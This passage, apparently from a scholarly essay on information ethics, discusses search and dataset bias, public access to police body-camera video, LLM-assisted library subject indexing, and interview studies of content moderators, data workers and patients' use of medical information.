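Noble found that by August 2012 pornography no longer led the results for "black girls" but still appeared in those for Latina and Asian girls. In 2020 Leon Yin and Aaron Sankin of The Markup, a news organization, found a similar problem in a less visible Google product, the tool that suggests search terms to advertisers. It suggested 435 terms for "Black girls", 203 of which Google's own filter flagged as adult, but no terms for "White girls". Google blocked the suggestions after the reporters got in touch. In both cases, Google fixed the reported phrase before the wider problem.

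### Who sees police video

Stacy Wood's 2017 article on police body cameras is also about access, in this case to police video. She wrote that supporters had presented the cameras as a check on officers' testimony, but that police also expected the video to clear them and companies expected to profit. Laws and policies lagged behind the purchases. Her argument implies that a recording brings accountability only if someone outside the police can obtain it.

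State law is often the first obstacle to public access. The Society of American Archivists' *Police Mobile Camera Footage as a Public Record* (2017) reports that 18 states and the District of Columbia had rules on body-camera footage and public records by April 2017, though some exempted the footage from public requests. *Open Data Policing* (Conti-Cook, 2019) describes how New York's Civil Rights Law §50-a shielded police records, even of proven misconduct on duty. It quotes a warning that a camera loses a primary purpose if only internal affairs can watch the video. New York repealed §50-a in 2020.

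Storage contracts involve a private company in handling police video. In the national survey *Adopting and Implementing Body-Worn Cameras*, 72.2% of agencies with cameras kept their footage with an outside cloud service. The radio station KCRW reported that Los Angeles police got free storage from Taser, the maker of their cameras, instead of paying the list price of $99 a month per officer. For 860 cameras, that price would come to about $1 million a year. The system logs every viewing, and the log could help an investigator if the police or the company releases it.

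Police departments also control much of the routine handling of video. In Colorado, each agency sets its own retention schedule within the state archives' rules, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Staff may have to blur faces before releasing video, and the cost can create long backlogs. Prosecutors can get video more easily, and 81.5% of the surveyed agencies had written policies for sharing it with them.

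Wood also tried to change this. She and Michelle Caswell asked the Society of American Archivists to support treating the footage as a public record and to press for policies that hold contractors accountable. The society adopted such a position in November 2017, with safeguards for bystanders' privacy. The draft included a promise of a working group to study the issue further, but the approved version does not. The position does not bind police departments, and *Police Body Cameras, A Decade Later* (Accurso, 2024) found that the footage was still often difficult to obtain.

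Wood's point applies to automated decisions. A benefits agency can log every step its software takes and still leave a refused applicant with no way to see the log.

### The same faults in machine learning

Cataloguers would recognize the history of ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled pictures that researchers used to train image-recognition systems. Its builders took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and paid online workers to match pictures to them. WordNet's words for people included slurs and moral judgments, so a worker could follow the instructions exactly and still attach an insult to a stranger's photograph.

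Kaiyu Yang and colleagues, including some of ImageNet's creators, reviewed these labels in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020), presented at the FAT* conference. They judged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories for people (56%) to be unsafe. Only 158 of the remaining 1,239 named something that people could readily recognize from a picture. Most of the others were inoffensive, but a system applying them would have to guess facts about people that photographs don't show. The harm to finished systems was probably smaller than one would expect from these numbers, because most researchers trained on a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which were for people.

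Libraries are now trying out language models for assigning subject headings. In a 2025 competition called LLMs4Subjects, teams built systems to suggest subjects for German and English records from a technical library, choosing from a German vocabulary of more than 200,000 terms. *Annif at SemEval-2025 Task 5* (2025), by Suominen, Inkinen and Lehtinen, describes an entry that combined older machine-learning methods with language models, which translated records and generated extra training examples. The system came first on the full vocabulary when the organizers scored its suggestions against librarians' earlier choices, but fourth when subject specialists judged them.

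The gap between first and fourth place is a reason not to judge quality only by agreement with old records. Olson's criticism goes further, because a system that picks from a fixed list cannot suggest a heading the list lacks, and a score based on past cataloguing rises when the system repeats a biased choice. Models newer than those of early 2025 may well match past records more closely, but that would not have removed "Illegal aliens" from any record. The competition did not test for bias, so how much of it such systems pass on is still unmeasured.

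### Are libraries poor guides?

One could object that a profession has little to teach about fairness if it took seven years to replace one heading but only weeks to adopt a president's heading. Berman's tally also supports this objection, with two changes refused or pending for each one accepted.

That would be a good reply to a claim that librarians have solved the problem, but their record is useful because it documents failures in detail, with the date, the old term, the new term and often the argument. Even if libraries behaved badly, a developer can learn from this record that a label can be offensive even when it is applied correctly, and that whoever maintains a shared vocabulary makes decisions for thousands of institutions that never discussed them.

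Watson's *Critiquing the Machine* draws several remedies from the literature, such as using alternative vocabularies and consulting the people a heading describes, and adds that changing words alone will not repair the harm. These recommendations do not come from trials that compared catalogues before and after. Some would also transfer badly to automated systems. The Library of Congress could list the 6,900 records that used a heading and revise them, but deleting a label from a dataset does not change the models already trained on it. A librarian who dislikes "Lake America" can override it in his own catalogue, but a job applicant cannot override the software that ranks her.

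## What interviews show about labour and the use of information

Social media companies have usually kept their detailed rules for removing posts private, so Sarah Roberts had to learn about them from the people who applied them. Olson could test the Dewey classification without interviews because its publisher prints the rules.

### Whom Roberts interviewed

In 2010, as a doctoral student in library and information science at the University of Illinois, Roberts read a New York Times article about people who screened uploaded pictures and videos for websites. At one firm they earned $8 to $12 an hour. She had never heard of such jobs. She wrote her dissertation about them and called the work "commercial content moderation".

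Roberts (2014) had difficulty finding moderators to interview for *Behind the Screen*. She put up flyers near a moderation company in Iowa but got no volunteers. Through personal contacts and emails to companies, she found seven people, whom she interviewed between June 2012 and January 2013. Three were current or former contract moderators at a large Silicon Valley company that she calls MegaTech. Two worked for a Canadian moderation firm, one as its chief operations officer and the other as a moderator based in Scotland. The last two came from a digital news company on the US East Coast, where one had reviewed readers' comments and the other had been an executive.

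Several of the moderators Roberts interviewed broke non-disclosure agreements by talking to her, so she changed everyone's name. She avoided asking about the worst thing they had seen, because the question might do harm, but most brought up disturbing material anyway.

### From upload to decision

At MegaTech, a user's video normally went online without a human check. It joined the moderators' queue only if another user flagged it as objectionable and the company's automatic filters, which handled matters such as copyright, had not already dealt with it. A moderator received ten videos at a time, each split into 30 or 40 still images, and pressed a key to apply a rule.

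The moderator Roberts calls Max Breen said he reviewed 1,500 to 2,000 videos a day. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, that is 14 to 19 seconds per video. The team tried to review each video within an hour of it being flagged.

The Security and Policy team, a small group of full-time employees, wrote the rules, which ran to dozens of pages. Users saw only vaguer guidelines. Breen said the company kept the exact rules secret because people who knew them would post material that barely complied, which is a sensible reason. He also said that the vague public wording gave the company "wiggle room".

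Roberts (2016), in *Commercial Content Moderation*, writes that a good moderator leaves no trace, so whatever is on the site seems to belong there naturally. Viewers could not tell whether a racist video was online because nobody had flagged it, because it was still in the queue, or because a moderator had found that the rules allowed it.

### The rule on blackface

MegaTech's rules did not treat blackface, in which performers darken their skin to caricature Black people, as hate speech by default. Breen, a white 24-year-old, objected at the weekly meetings with the policy team. He told Roberts that he had "probably ten meltdowns" about it and that the team always let him speak but never changed the rule.

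Roberts thinks the company allowed such videos partly for profit. Offensive videos can attract large audiences, and a site with a reputation for strictness may lose users whose attention it sells to advertisers. Her evidence for this motive is weaker than her evidence for the rule, because she interviewed nobody on the policy team and Breen did not tell her what reasons its members gave. She accepts that concern for free expression may also have been a reason.

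The moderators described other rules that outsiders could not have guessed. Josh Santos said the company left up graphic footage of the war in Syria but took down very similar footage of the drug war in Mexico, which the policy team did not consider newsworthy enough. He suspected the difference came from one team member's strong interest in the Middle East. The third moderator, Caitlyn Brooks, also knew of the difference but not the reason. Santos also said the company allowed videos from al-Qaeda until a newspaper wrote about them.

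Roberts's main contribution to the ethics of algorithms is to show that some of what looks like a machine's output is human judgement, made by people following commercial rules they may think wrong. If an auditor had found that users in Mexico lost more videos than users in Syria, she might well have blamed a biased filter. Engineers might then have retrained the filter without any effect, because the cause was a rule that some people had written and others applied.

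### What the work cost the moderators

Roberts also asks what happens to the people who judge, whom fairness measures leave out. MegaTech hired its moderators through outside agencies for one year. After a three-month break they could return for a second year, but then they had to leave the team. The job came without health insurance, although the pay was good for recent graduates. Santos earned three times what he had made as a restaurant server.

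Breen said the company had promised access to counselling but nobody told him how to get it. By the time Santos and Brooks spoke to Roberts, a psychologist was visiting the team, but Brooks left a group session more stressed than when she arrived.

Breen gained weight and drank more during his year at MegaTech. He tried to break up with his girlfriend before realizing that he was taking his problems at work out on her, and he called the effect of what he had seen "permanently damaging". Roberts noticed that all three moderators said the work barely affected them and then described ways it did. Her interpretation is convincing for Breen, because he supplied the details himself, but less so for Brooks, who had been in the job for three months and mostly insisted that she was fine.

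The moderators described benefits as well as harms in the job. Santos called it one of the least stressful years of his life, though he also compared it to factory work. He had introduced a faster way to report suicidal messages, and said the authorities credited the team with preventing nine suicides, out of about 800 videos. Breen found the worst days easier to bear because he could send evidence of child abuse straight to investigators.

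### Moderators and data workers since 2025

Recent studies have covered many more workers, including those who label data for AI, for example by tagging pictures or grading a chatbot's answers. The German development agency GIZ classes both kinds of job as data work in *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026).

The labour rights group Equidem interviewed 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) reports severe psychological, sexual and economic harm among these workers, whose work served platforms including Meta's, TikTok and ChatGPT. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) summarizes the companies' replies. Meta said it requires its contractors to provide trained support on site around the clock, but this requirement doesn't show what support workers receive. OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence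 for the claims.

The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) and its partners surveyed 160 US data workers, interviewed 15 in depth, and concluded that the poor conditions known from the Global South are also widespread in the United States. Futurism reports that in 2025 research by the Communication Workers of America, the union's parent organization, 22% of such workers said they had experienced homelessness. Unions have an interest in findings like these, and the 160 people surveyed may not be typical of the whole workforce.

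Pay still varies widely between countries. The Nation (2025) reports that US contractors who rate the output of Google's AI start at $16 an hour, more than their Kenyan counterparts earn, and that those with advanced degrees can make $20 or more.

One of the workers in that article, Rachael Sawyer, helps train Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent content. At MegaTech, people made their decisions after the filters had run, whereas Sawyer's judgements help shape the filter. Better automation can therefore reduce the number of people who look at each post without removing human judgement from the result. It also makes that judgement harder to trace, because no particular worker decided to remove the post. The jobs can also disappear quickly. Data Workers' Inquiry's *Unveiling The Invisible Lives of TikTok Data Workers in London* (2026) describes the experiences of eleven workers before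 TikTok's mass layoffs of trust and safety staff in August 2025.

### What patients do with medical information

Christine Wolf studied what people do with information once they have it. This is an old question in information science, and Wolf and Veinot cite work on it from 1968. They complain that earlier researchers often recorded which sources people consulted but not how those people used the information.

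The study analysed 60 interviews from 2011 and 2012 in a Midwestern state. Thirty were with individual patients, half with type 2 diabetes and half with HIV/AIDS, and 30 were with the same patients and their relatives or close friends. In all, 72 people took part. The patients had lived with their illness for an average of 13 years.

Wolf and Veinot found four ways patients used biomedical information, which came from places like laboratories and hospitals. One was to understand their own bodies. A woman with diabetes put her readings in a spreadsheet and saw that they rose at stressful times. Another was to work out where they stood with other people. A man with HIV learned how little his brother understood when the brother told him not to sit in his truck.

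Patients also used medical information to keep control of their treatment. One man thought his doctor was raising his insulin too cautiously, by five or six units at a time. He took 25 more units each morning and said his long-term blood sugar fell considerably. A student with HIV sometimes skipped a drug that made him dizzy, until a blood test showed the virus had increased after two missed days. Finally, patients used what they knew to gain authority over others, for example by warning relatives about their diet.

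These findings count against the assumption that patients who use medical information are simply following instructions. Wolf and Veinot did not test whether the patients' choices were medically wise. They also point out that they chose participants deliberately rather than at random, and found most of them through clinics and other organizations. People with less access to medicine might behave differently.

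### Wolf's research in technology companies

Before the panel met, Wolf (2018) wrote about how people in high-tech work use information and engage with strategic decisions. Her paper, *Reckoning With*, was for a conference in Sheffield that March.

For *Who needs to know what, when?* (2021), Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues interviewed 30 people at a large technology company about explaining AI systems to colleagues and clients. All of them worked on systems that process text. A data scientist said clients would ask whether they could change a factor the system had pointed out, such as the number of dependents on a loan application, and if not, how it helped to know about it. Business users found one standard chart of the reasons for a prediction so confusing that they asked for a short text instead.

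Some employees also withheld information to protect the company's technology. The researchers interviewed no end users, so their evidence about what helps clients comes from the people who built, designed or managed the systems.

### What follows for transparency

We can reasonably infer from this research that disclosed information helps people correct a decision only if their circumstances let them act on it, though none of these researchers tested that claim. The man with diabetes could act on his blood test because he had insulin at home and could check the result later. A loan applicant who learns that her dependents counted against her has nothing comparable she can change.

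Breen's experience at MegaTech supports the inference. He knew exactly what the rule on blackface was and could argue every week with the people who wrote it, but he had no power to change it. If the company had published the rule, users would have known as much as he did but would still have needed a way to make the company reconsider.

A journalist or regulator may be able to act on a disclosure that is useless to the person a decision affects, as ProPublica did with data on COMPAS. Information can also matter when there is nothing to correct. One man with HIV already knew what his father told him about the illness, but he was glad that his father was thinking of him.

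### Is this a question for employment law?

One objection is that pay, contracts and counselling are matters for employment law rather than for the ethics of algorithms. Better working conditions do not guarantee better moderation. Health insurance for moderators would not have removed any blackface videos from MegaTech, and a well-paid team can enforce a bad rule. Unions are also better placed than computer scientists to negotiate wages, and in April 2025 moderators launched an alliance of unions across nine countries.

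Roberts can reply that the terms of employment also shaped the decisions. Non-disclosure agreements helped keep the rules secret. Short contracts left the people who knew the rules best with little influence over them, as Santos complained. Haste probably mattered too. Moderators told Roberts that hate speech was hard to judge because the offending words might be a small part of a long video, and someone who reviews 1,500 videos a day can rarely watch one to the end.

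US legislators made a similar argument about data workers in a letter that the UCLA Anderson Review quotes, warning that bad conditions could make AI systems less accurate and more biased. Neither the legislators nor Roberts measured how many errors these conditions cause. A company could find out by having rested reviewers recheck a sample of decisions from the start and end of each shift. Even if the error rates were the same, running the system would still harm moderators.

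### How much can a few interviews prove?

Small interview studies cannot show how common a practice is. Roberts interviewed seven people, three of them at MegaTech, and all seven worked in English for Western companies. She acknowledged that she had not reached workers in distant call centres or on websites that pay by the task. Wolf and Veinot's sample was larger but not random.

But a few good interviews can establish that something happens and how it works, which gives later researchers something definite to count. Breen's account alone, if accurate, refutes the idea that only software and users determine what appears on a platform. Similarly, one patient who changes his own insulin dose shows that a person can use medical information without following medical advice.

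Counting moderators would require the companies' help. Executives told Roberts that even they could not estimate the size of the moderation industry, and no trade association kept figures. In 2013, a reporter from the US broadcaster NPR asked major technology companies to let her speak to their moderators, and all of them refused.
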